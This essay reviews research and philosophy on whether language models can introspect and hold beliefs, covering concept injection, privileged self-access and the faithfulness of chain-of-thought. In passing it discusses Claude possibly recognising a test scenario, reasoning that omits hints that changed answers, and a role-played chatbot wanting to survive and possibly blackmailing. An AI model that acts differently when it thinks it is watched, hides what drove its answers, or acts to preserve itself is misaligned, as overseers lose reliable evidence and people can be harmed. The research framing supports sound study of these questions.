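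Nobody designs the connection between a language model's self-reports and its internal states. It develops during training, if at all, and training also gives models other ways to produce convincing self-descriptions. Human writing is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can learn to imitate those descriptions without drawing on its own internal states. Developers then train it further on how an assistant should talk about itself, which can teach it to deny having thoughts as easily as to claim them. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) adds that ordinary training includes no mechanism that gives a model feedback about its internal functioning.

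"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance, also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That would be a good guess about how a person did the addition, but it didn't match the process the researchers found in the model.

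### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out what a model's description of its own state must satisfy before it demonstrates introspection:

- Accuracy. The description must be true.
- Grounding. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network only because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
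- Internality. The state must not influence the description only through text the model has already written. A model that researchers have steered towards the sea may notice, after a few sentences, that it keeps mentioning the sea.
- Metacognitive representation. The model must internally register something about its state, and not merely put the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that word has become likely, without having recognised anything about itself.

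The first two conditions matter most to someone who wants to know what a model believes. A model that discovers its obsession by rereading its own sentences may still report it reliably, even though anyone else could have read them. The last two conditions determine whether an observer can learn something from the report that isn't in the transcript, and whether "introspection" is the right word for it.

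### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, Lindsey changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. The procedure, called concept injection, has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", record its activation just before it replies, and subtract its average activation for similar prompts about other words. The difference represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
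3. On some trials, add the difference to the model's activations at one layer while it reads the question and answers. On the others, add nothing.
4. Have another model judge the reply. It counts as a success only if it makes sense, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

The last requirement matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

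With 50 randomly selected words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models that Lindsey tested, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no" didn't make the model say "yes" more often, so injection doesn't simply make it say "yes" to any question.

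These figures make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. After seeing no false alarms in 100 trials, researchers can be fairly confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 3%. If the rate were 3% and they injected a concept on half of all trials, a positive report would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to about 87%, while the absence of one would lower it only to about 45%.

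Even a successful report may contain many invented details. When the injected concept was "constellations", the model said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The experiment shows that the model detected something and named the concept, but provides no evidence for the vividness. In one unsuccessful trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

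Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had said it. When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, it tended to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's report of its intention must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This also meant that Lindsey could induce a false report by altering them.

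### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

It is less clear what the model detects. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats the concept-injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Its wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concept, and three-quarters of them were "apple".

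Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began to answer, it still detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses what, and that it often names the right concept only because continued steering makes it talk about that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a genuine signal is followed by a confabulated explanation.

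Steering also made Qwen more willing to accept strange claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of its usable replies that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it accepted either claim at that setting, so its reports do seem to contain a real signal, but some of the positive ones probably have nothing to do with detection.

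Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's design can't distinguish "someone has altered my activations" from "my current state is unusual", because both are true on the same trials. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but didn't alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought on these trials too.

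That mistake is understandable with only two answers available, since "no intervention" isn't quite right either. The errors were more serious when the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama still did little better than chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Even a stronger result would not have established introspection in the sense that matters to Singh and colleagues. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew larger than some threshold. Its reports would be reliable and grounded, even though it represented nothing about its own states. That is a reason not to credit the program with self-knowledge, but its output would still be useful evidence, as a smoke alarm is useful without understanding fire. The confusion between prompts and injections weakens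 the reports as evidence more, because it shows that the same answer can have several causes.

### How an injected state reaches the answer

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three smaller open models could tell where their activations had changed, which a vague sense that something is unusual would not reveal. The researchers gave each model a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to name that word's label or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer anything from what it had already written.

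| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials. Still, the text was the same wherever the injection occurred, so the models could have identified the correct label only from their activations.

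Zou and colleagues then traced the answer to two groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different position from the one they had altered, the model most often named the new position. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still carried the position.

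A model can therefore deny something about itself even when the information needed for a correct report is present. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Gemma 3 27B. Removing a direction in its activations that produces refusals raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. Training a model to refuse requests and to deny having thoughts seems to suppress some correct reports along with the false ones.

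But further training also makes the reports informative. Before that training, the same Gemma model reported detecting a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one was present. In another family of models, the ability to tell whether a thought was present appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate good answers. So two models with the same underlying network can differ in how much their reports should be believed.

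### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Researchers also compare models with outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report it more reliably than an outsider with the same evidence and comparable resources.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence that models have such access. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They then trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour to predict the same properties of the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, and they remained accurate after the researchers deliberately changed the first model's behaviour. However, the method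 failed on more complex tasks.

The first model may have simulated its own answer and then identified the required property in it. Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model privileged access, since nobody else can run exactly the same process so easily. But they deny that it requires the model to represent its own states. People do something similar when they imagine a holiday to find out whether they would enjoy it.

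In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models, none of them trained to predict themselves, which of two sentences was more grammatical or which word was likely to come next. They compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no such advantage. The models often answered correctly, but apparently from knowledge of English that similar models shared.

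Some researchers had suggested that a model introspects in a minimal sense if it can infer its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word, from a sentence it has just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote either factual or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and imaginary creatures called murlocs, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When asked for a crazy sentence, they tended to answer "high" whatever the setting was. An outsider who reads the sentence can make the same inference and the same mistake.

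Singh and colleagues found this problem in another experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. A model saw sentences describing good or bad actions, each with a label that researchers had computed by applying a probe to the model's activations, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. But a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted some of these labels at least as well. When the researchers trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its output no longer followed the moral content, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

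These results are compatible if privileged access exists for some facts and some training histories but not others. They also show how hard such access is to demonstrate. Lederman and Mahowald first argued that their models had direct access to injections rather than inferring them, because a model steered at some layers reported an injection in itself far more often than in another model it had read about. They later noticed that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, the difference disappeared. A shorter question about another model restored part of the difference, but the result depended so much on wording that they lost confidence in their original conclusion.

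### Reports that follow the wrong cause

A more basic limitation of concept injection is that researchers inject states that wouldn't normally occur. A model might notice tampering and still be unable to report its ordinary states. It might also report its ordinary states correctly but fail to notice tampering. For example, a person asked for the temperature outside may answer "warm" because it is July, without looking at the thermometer. She will usually be right, but she would give the same answer if the thermometer were broken.

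*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary training can produce reports of this kind. The researchers trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports closely followed the real values. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value with a random one while the model was running, the reports for many neurons, especially in later layers, no longer followed the value at all. The model had apparently learned to predict the neuron's value from other signals that usually vary with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

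Both kinds of test are therefore necessary.

| Does the report follow ordinary values? | Does it follow values that researchers insert? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Causal bypass |
| No | Yes | The model detects tampering but can't read the ordinary state |
| Yes | Yes | The report is grounded |

Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting random values during training and rewarding the model for reporting them. Its reports then followed both inserted and ordinary values, and they stayed more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill transferred to new positions in a text but not to neurons the model hadn't practised on. Training a model to report a handful of its states accurately therefore gives no reason to assume that its other reports are grounded.

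Beliefs and preferences are harder to replace than a neuron's value, so researchers need another way to tell whether a report about them has the right cause. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a cause shared by the report and the behaviour. They trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. Random numbers determined how much he cared about each attribute, and the model saw only his choices, not the numbers. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state those numbers. Strictly speaking, the question was about Gregor, but his preferences existed only in the training examples and in what the model had learned from them.

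After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with its own reports. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. By then, it seems to have stored the preferences in earlier layers, where the mechanisms that produce reports could use them.

Atkinson and colleagues next trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For every model, they measured how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, the same layer contributed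 most to both tasks.

In principle, an auditor could use this measurement when she can't check whether the reports are true. It isn't ready for that, because all the accurate models descended from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the measurement may partly reflect training stage rather than accuracy. A model might also use the same components for both tasks but deliberately report something false.

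### Reasoning written before the answer

People often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as a report of how it reached its conclusion. Unlike an explanation the model gives afterwards, this reasoning helps produce the conclusion, but it may still omit something that mattered.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and current models may have quite different rates. But the result is another reason not to read much into Claude's silence about a test in the Kyle transcript.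 Researchers can catch such omissions by comparing answers with and without the hint, as this study did, to see whether the hint influenced the model.

### Why reports can't be the only foundation

Every experiment described so far needed a way to identify the relevant state or cause without relying on the report. Johansson and Hall's group knew which photograph each person had picked. Lindsey knew which concept he had injected, and Tang and colleagues had recorded the neuron's value.

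To show that a report is grounded, meaning that it depends on the state it describes, an experimenter has to compare cases in which the state differs, and she needs evidence of the difference other than the report. Otherwise the report and the state will appear to agree perfectly, however the report was produced. Rephrasing the question doesn't help much, because a model can repeat the same trained answer consistently. Agreement with outside observers isn't enough either, since Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their own behavior much as outsiders did, and both groups were wrong.

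The view that nobody can know what a model believes without a self-report makes it difficult to show that self-reports are reliable. If measurements and behaviour alone never give knowledge of the belief, they can't be used to establish that the reports are accurate. Someone who holds this view could reply that people are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt, as some philosophers hold about human testimony. But there are plenty of reasons to doubt language models' self-reports, including the descriptions of thought in their training text and their invented accounts of how they do arithmetic.

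Once researchers have shown that a certain kind of self-report from a model is reliable under certain conditions, they can rely on such reports under those conditions without independently checking each one. Doctors similarly rely on patients to say where it hurts.

Researchers could run two versions of the Kyle scenario, one normal and one with the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" removed while Claude reads the emails. They would then insert the same reply into both conversations, stop interfering, and ask whether Claude had thought it was a test. If Claude said yes equally often in both versions, it would probably be working out the answer afresh from the text. If it said yes less often after the removal, its report would seem to depend on what it had represented earlier. The removal might also make it harder for Claude to work out the answer afresh, so the researchers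 would need to check that it could still recognise the scenario as artificial when asked about the emails themselves.

A deeper objection is that the independent measures aren't independent, because they rest on human self-reports. Psychologists learned which behaviour goes with which belief partly by talking to people, and they would hardly have trusted a measure that conflicted with everything people said about their beliefs. Researchers then applied the same assumptions to models.

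A measure can come to correct the reports that people first used to calibrate it. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with what felt hot and cold. But if someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. We now trust the thermometer over the hands because thermometers agree with one another and help predict such things as when water freezes. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson used shoppers' statements about which stockings were best to show that the shoppers' explanations for their choices were incomplete.

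Many of the measures used on models also depend less on self-reports than the objection assumes. The labels for truth probes come from facts about cities and plants. The direction for "bread" comes from a prompt about bread, and researchers can confirm what it represents by checking whether it makes the model talk about bread. These methods rely on assertions and the ordinary meanings of words, not on a model's reports about its inner states.

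The objection is stronger when the only support for a measure is that it matched people's self-reports, because a sign that accompanies some state in people may not accompany it in a model. Geiping makes a related complaint about probes, which are themselves interpretations of activations, calibrated on data. He notes that researchers have no objective signal for checking a probe that is supposed to show whether a model finds an action good or bad. But if a model says which of its components was most active at a given word, they can look it up.

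## Do beliefs require consciousness, language or a stable self?

Suppose every kind of test indicated that Claude believed it was being tested in the Kyle transcript. Attributing that belief to Claude predicts what it does, researchers find an internal state with that content, changing the state changes Claude's decision, and Claude gives a grounded self-report of the belief. Some philosophers would still deny that Claude believed anything. They think a belief belongs to a subject, someone to whom things seem a certain way, and that these tests show only that a system works as if there were a subject. More tests of the same kind can't answer this objection, so we have to ask what these philosophers think a subject needs.

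### Searle on original and derived meaning

The word "milk" on a shopping list means milk because people use it that way, but a person's thought that there is no milk left is about milk whether or not anybody interprets it. In *Intentionality* (1983), the philosopher John Searle said that the list has only derived meaning, while the thought has meaning of its own, which philosophers call original. He later added that some descriptions attribute no real meaning, as when a gardener says the lawn is thirsty.

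Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, applies this to computers. He imagined sitting in a room and using an English rulebook to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer also only follows rules, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding. On this view, when Claude writes "This is a test", the sentence has only the meaning people give it. The same is true of an activation that researchers label "fictional".

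An activation's effects don't depend on its label. When researchers edited the Othello model's record of the board, its moves changed. Searle would say that an activation can cause moves without being about a board, because a thought about a board can be wrong and a mere cause can't. Millière and Buckner describe how other philosophers try to explain error without an interpreter. Flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and never be mistaken. But evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so on this account the state is mistaken when a bee triggers it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on human preferences can similarly give a model's states the function of tracking facts, since it favours states that lead to accurate answers.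 Searle rejected such accounts because he thought that things have functions only relative to someone's interests.

Searle also made consciousness a condition of original meaning, as Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. In Searle's view, a sleeping person can believe that Paris is the capital of France, but only because the belief could become conscious. Meeting this condition does not require a self-report or the ability to give one. A completely paralysed person still has beliefs, and Searle had no doubt that dogs do. A self-report is not sufficient either, since the man in the Chinese room could pass out the Chinese for "I believe you" without knowing what he had said.

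If Searle is right, whether Claude believed it faced a test depends on whether Claude is conscious, which none of the experiments on test awareness measured. Against this view, Shevlin points out that psychologists explain people's behaviour by unconscious attitudes and biases, and that researchers explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious. Searle could reply that some of these explanations are only figurative, like calling a lawn thirsty, but he would then need to explain why they predict so much more than talk about lawns does.

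### Davidson on surprise

Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs, for reasons that have little to do with consciousness. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued roughly that anyone with beliefs must have the concept of a belief, meaning something that can be true or false whatever the believer thinks. For example, suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and is surprised to find nothing. To be surprised in this way, he has to realise that his belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief. Davidson thought that only a creature that interprets other people's speech can have this concept, because interpretation requires distinguishing what a speaker holds true from what is true.

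Davidson knew that people would go on using beliefs to explain what dogs do. He compared them to someone who watches a heat-seeking missile without knowing how it works. That observer may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy a plane, and he may be reasonable to say so, but he would be wrong. An interpretationist can reply that engineers have a better explanation of the missile, while nobody has that kind of explanation for the dog.

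Both steps of the argument are open to question. A dog that finds its bowl empty may look for food elsewhere. It must register that the bowl isn't as it expected, but this doesn't obviously require a thought about its own expectation. If infants understood false beliefs before they could talk, the concept of belief would come before language, but the failed replications leave this undecided.

Davidson comes closer than Searle to requiring self-reports. He requires a believer to have language and the concept of belief, and a creature with both will normally be able to say "I thought the coin was there". This amounts to requiring something like a general capacity to report beliefs. The creature doesn't have to actually report its beliefs, or be able to report all of them. For example, a man may believe that his brother cheated him but be unable to admit it to himself.

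This condition excludes dogs and babies but seems to favour language models, which write fluently about who believes what. But Davidson didn't think fluency was enough. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he objected that a judge who only exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine can't see how the machine's words are connected to things. If they aren't connected to anything, a model's sentence "I thought the coin was there" isn't about coins or beliefs.

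### Are a model's words meaningless?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

For the premise about words, they imagine that Sita sees a sports bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports bat. Most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. Intentions also determine what "tall" means when she says that a 130 cm boy is tall, since he is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

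Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this applies even to words that are not ambiguous or vague, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions narrow the choice, but something must determine which conventions a speaker is following. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and Sita's intention determines which she is speaking.

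These intentions can be implicit. On their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she intends the animal if the animal concept leads her to speak. She needn't be able to report this. So a view on which intentions are essential to meaning also doesn't require self-reports, or even the ability to give them.

For the premise about models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

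- Models break text into tokens in whatever way makes processing efficient, so a token often isn't a unit of meaning.
- "Bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can process amino acids or brain scans, and nothing in it registers that its numbers stand for words.
- A model draws each token partly at random from candidates that may lead to incompatible answers, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of saying the same thing.

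The point about "bat" holds only for the model's first step. Millière and Buckner explain that each token starts with a generic list of numbers, which the layers then adjust to fit the context. Researchers could compare the activations for "bat" in a text about caves and a text about cricket, swap them, and see whether the model goes on to write about the animal or the sport. If the continuation changed with the swap, the model would have two states for one word, and the state it was in would explain what it wrote. Such a state would be close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves call an implicit intention.

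They could still object that neither state has anything to do with real bats. The fact that the same numbers might stand for amino acids doesn't establish this, because a nerve impulse considered in isolation might equally stand for a sound or a smell. Its meaning depends on what it is connected to, so the question is whether text written by people gives a model the right connection.

### Borrowing meaning from a community

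Externalists think that a language model's words can refer to things, because what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this view with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until an unreliable website tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She can refer to him without having met him or having any true beliefs about him, because she got his name from people who use it to refer to him. Language models also get their words from people who use them to refer to things.

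Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept most of this but insist that a speaker must intend to borrow a word's reference. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, remarked that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that borrowing requires at most a very slight intention to use words as the community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this isn't enough, because a general intention to speak like other people doesn't settle whether someone who says "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment.

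Some externalists therefore try to do without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a reference. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that under this rule, if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name "Muhammad", the model would refer to the boxer even when telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This is a serious problem for a rule based only on training, but a rule that also included the conversation could handle it, since the name in the reply comes from the customer's own message.

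If the externalists are right, it follows only that a model's words have meaning, which might be no more than derived meaning in Searle's sense. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, for example, is about pesticides, although the photocopier has no beliefs about them. Emma Borg thinks that models' sentences inherit their content from the linguistic community, but denies that models have original intentionality.

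The meaninglessness argument is also less useful against belief than it may seem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that models' words are meaningless from the premise that models lack the relevant attitudes, so it is circular to cite that meaninglessness as evidence that models lack attitudes. The case against belief has to rest instead on their claims about how models process text, and evidence from inside the models can count against those claims.

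If they are right, however, a model that writes "the probability is 0.2" has asserted nothing. Readers give the words a meaning, as a walker might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can learn a great deal from such words. Smolin and Wilder's predictions would be just as accurate, but it would be hard to justify using the stated probability to set the scale of the model's belief, since that probability would not express a belief.

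### A less demanding kind of belief

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept some attributions of belief and desire to language models but urge caution about more ambitious claims, such as that models are conscious. They call this position modest inflationism. They reason that a model could meet the conditions of a representationalist account of belief, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, whereas consciousness involves experiences such as pain or joy, which many theorists think require a much more integrated system.

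But Fodor's account of belief may be false. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that they don't need the account to capture everything about human belief. A model that meets its conditions has beliefs in that sense, which they call F-beliefs. One could object that this makes the claim trivial, since anything has beliefs if you define "belief" to fit it. They answer that F-beliefs are a simple but real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary invention, and that human beliefs may be F-beliefs that also involve self-awareness or emotion.

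That answer is convincing to the extent that F-beliefs explain something. If a single state explained both a model's estimates and its decisions about a patient, finding it would be a real discovery, because no definition could guarantee that such a state exists. But calling the state mental doesn't answer Searle, who would accept that it exists and deny that it is mental.

Grzankowski and colleagues also treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models as fallible evidence about what "belief" means. But people readily attribute consciousness to models too. Shevlin cites a study in which about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a nonzero chance of having conscious experiences, and he adds that companies deliberately design chatbots to seem human. Popular usage therefore can't explain why we should accept attributions of belief but be wary of attributions of consciousness; the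 explanation has to come from the difference in what the two states require.

### What the redefinition gives up

Chalmers's generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat has, go further because they don't presuppose a mind. He has a separate project, which he calls mentalistic interpretability, for finding out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs. He suspects that there are several notions of belief, and that the dispute over which is the real one is partly about words.

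Whether Claude's state is called a belief matters little to the tester in the Kyle case, because the warning that the result may not generalise applies either way. Chalmers also expects generalized attitudes to follow the belief-desire-action principle, at least roughly, and most of the predictive value of talk about beliefs comes from that principle.

Researchers who use the word "belief" for a model's generalized attitudes cannot assume that the model shares the rest of human psychology. For example, evidence against a cherished belief makes people uncomfortable, and Grzankowski and colleagues mention a theory that makes such discomfort part of what a belief is. Showing only that a model has a generalized attitude gives researchers no reason to expect similar discomfort. They would have to test separately whether the model resists unwelcome evidence.

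Generalized attitudes don't have the moral consequences of ordinary beliefs and intentions either. We blame a person who knowingly misleads someone, but not a faulty thermostat that misrepresents the temperature. Chalmers raises the possibility that reading the thoughts of a conscious, reflective AI system would violate its privacy. Generalized attitudes alone wouldn't give a system a right to privacy. Anyone who reports that a model "lied" or "wanted to survive" therefore needs to make clear which sense they mean, because readers will assume the ordinary one.

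### Who wants something when a model writes "I want"?

Someone who attributes beliefs and desires to Claude still has to say what "Claude" refers to. It can refer to the trained network, which may be holding thousands of conversations at once, or to an instance, which is the network together with the text of one conversation. It can also refer to a character, the helpful assistant that the network portrays in most of those conversations but could stop portraying if a user asked it to play a different role.

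Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing characters. One of their examples is a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who played this way would have been lying when she said she had an object in mind. On Shanahan's account, the model was producing what a player of the game would say. Researchers could examine its activations to see whether it had also settled on an object, as they did with the rhyme for "grab it".

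"I want to keep running" then reads like a line in a play. It is evidence about which character the model is portraying, and so about what it will write next, but it isn't testimony about what the network wants. Shevlin describes a case in which Anthropic had an instance of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. A shopkeeper in a story could sincerely intend to do this, so treating Claudius as a character explains the announcement without attributing the intention to the network.

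The sentence can still be harmful under this reading. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do as much damage as a person under threat, if it could send emails or spend money. A blackmail letter, for example, can harm its recipient even if the sender is playing a role.

The account has a gap, which its proponents recognised. An actor's character sounds furious because the actor intends to portray fury. Shevlin asks what explains a model's performance if nobody is performing. One possible answer comes from exquisite corpse, a game in which the Surrealists added to a drawing or story while seeing only part of what others had contributed. The result usually made some sense, although no one had planned it. A model might likewise assemble a character from fragments of human writing. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted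 between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web, examine images and use other tools.

If the role-play account instead treats the network as the actor, it has to attribute an intention to the network, such as the intention to portray a good assistant. That would move the attribution from the character to the network without removing it.

### Five lines of reasoning from one starting point

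One experiment by Smolin and Wilder addresses part of this question by measuring how far beliefs belong to the network and how far to an instance. A model answered five times after each of five passages of reasoning about the same case, and about half of the variation between its answers depended on the passage. The instruction to reason didn't ask for a number, so that answers following the same passage would share its reasoning without simply copying a figure from it.

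Suppose the answers are 0.2 and 0.3 after one passage of reasoning, and 0.6 and 0.7 after another. Almost all the variation is then between the passages, and the reasoning has led two instances of the same network to different views. If each passage were followed by the same mix of high and low answers, the reasoning would make no difference. On average over 30 cases of each kind, the real models typically fell about halfway between these extremes.

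The researchers also put all 16 original requests to the model after every passage. They used the model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, and vice versa, with evidence from either the same passage or a different passage about the same case. Evidence from a different passage usually gave fairly good predictions, so instances of one network tend to share beliefs. Evidence from the same passage generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

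The figure of one half is a proportion, so it doesn't show how far apart the instances were. If all 25 answers to a case lay between 0.19 and 0.21, the passage might explain half of that variation, but the variation would be too small to matter. The gain in prediction therefore matters more, because it shows that the differences between passages affected what the models decided.

People also change their minds as they think, and we still count them as the same person. But a person follows one line of thought at a time, whereas a network can run all five at once and reach five incompatible estimates. If we attributed all five to the network as its current beliefs, it would be wildly inconsistent. It makes more sense to attribute a judgement to the instance that reached it, and to attribute to the network what its instances share, such as knowledge of the rules of Werewolf. An instance may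 last for only one conversation, but that is long enough to weigh evidence and act on it, so a belief doesn't seem to require a self that persists between conversations.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled who the believer is, and this experiment didn't vary the character. Researchers could extend it by having the network reason as a cautious nurse in some branches and a gambler in others, then comparing its decisions and stated probabilities. If both depended much more on the character than on the particular passage, the character would be a useful unit for predicting what the model does.

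The same method would clarify the claim about Kyle. Researchers could return to the point where Claude had just read the emails, sample a hundred continuations and decode the activations in each. If nearly all of them showed signs of suspicion, researchers could fairly say that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to believe this scenario is a test. If only a few did, the belief would be a property of those runs and not of the network.
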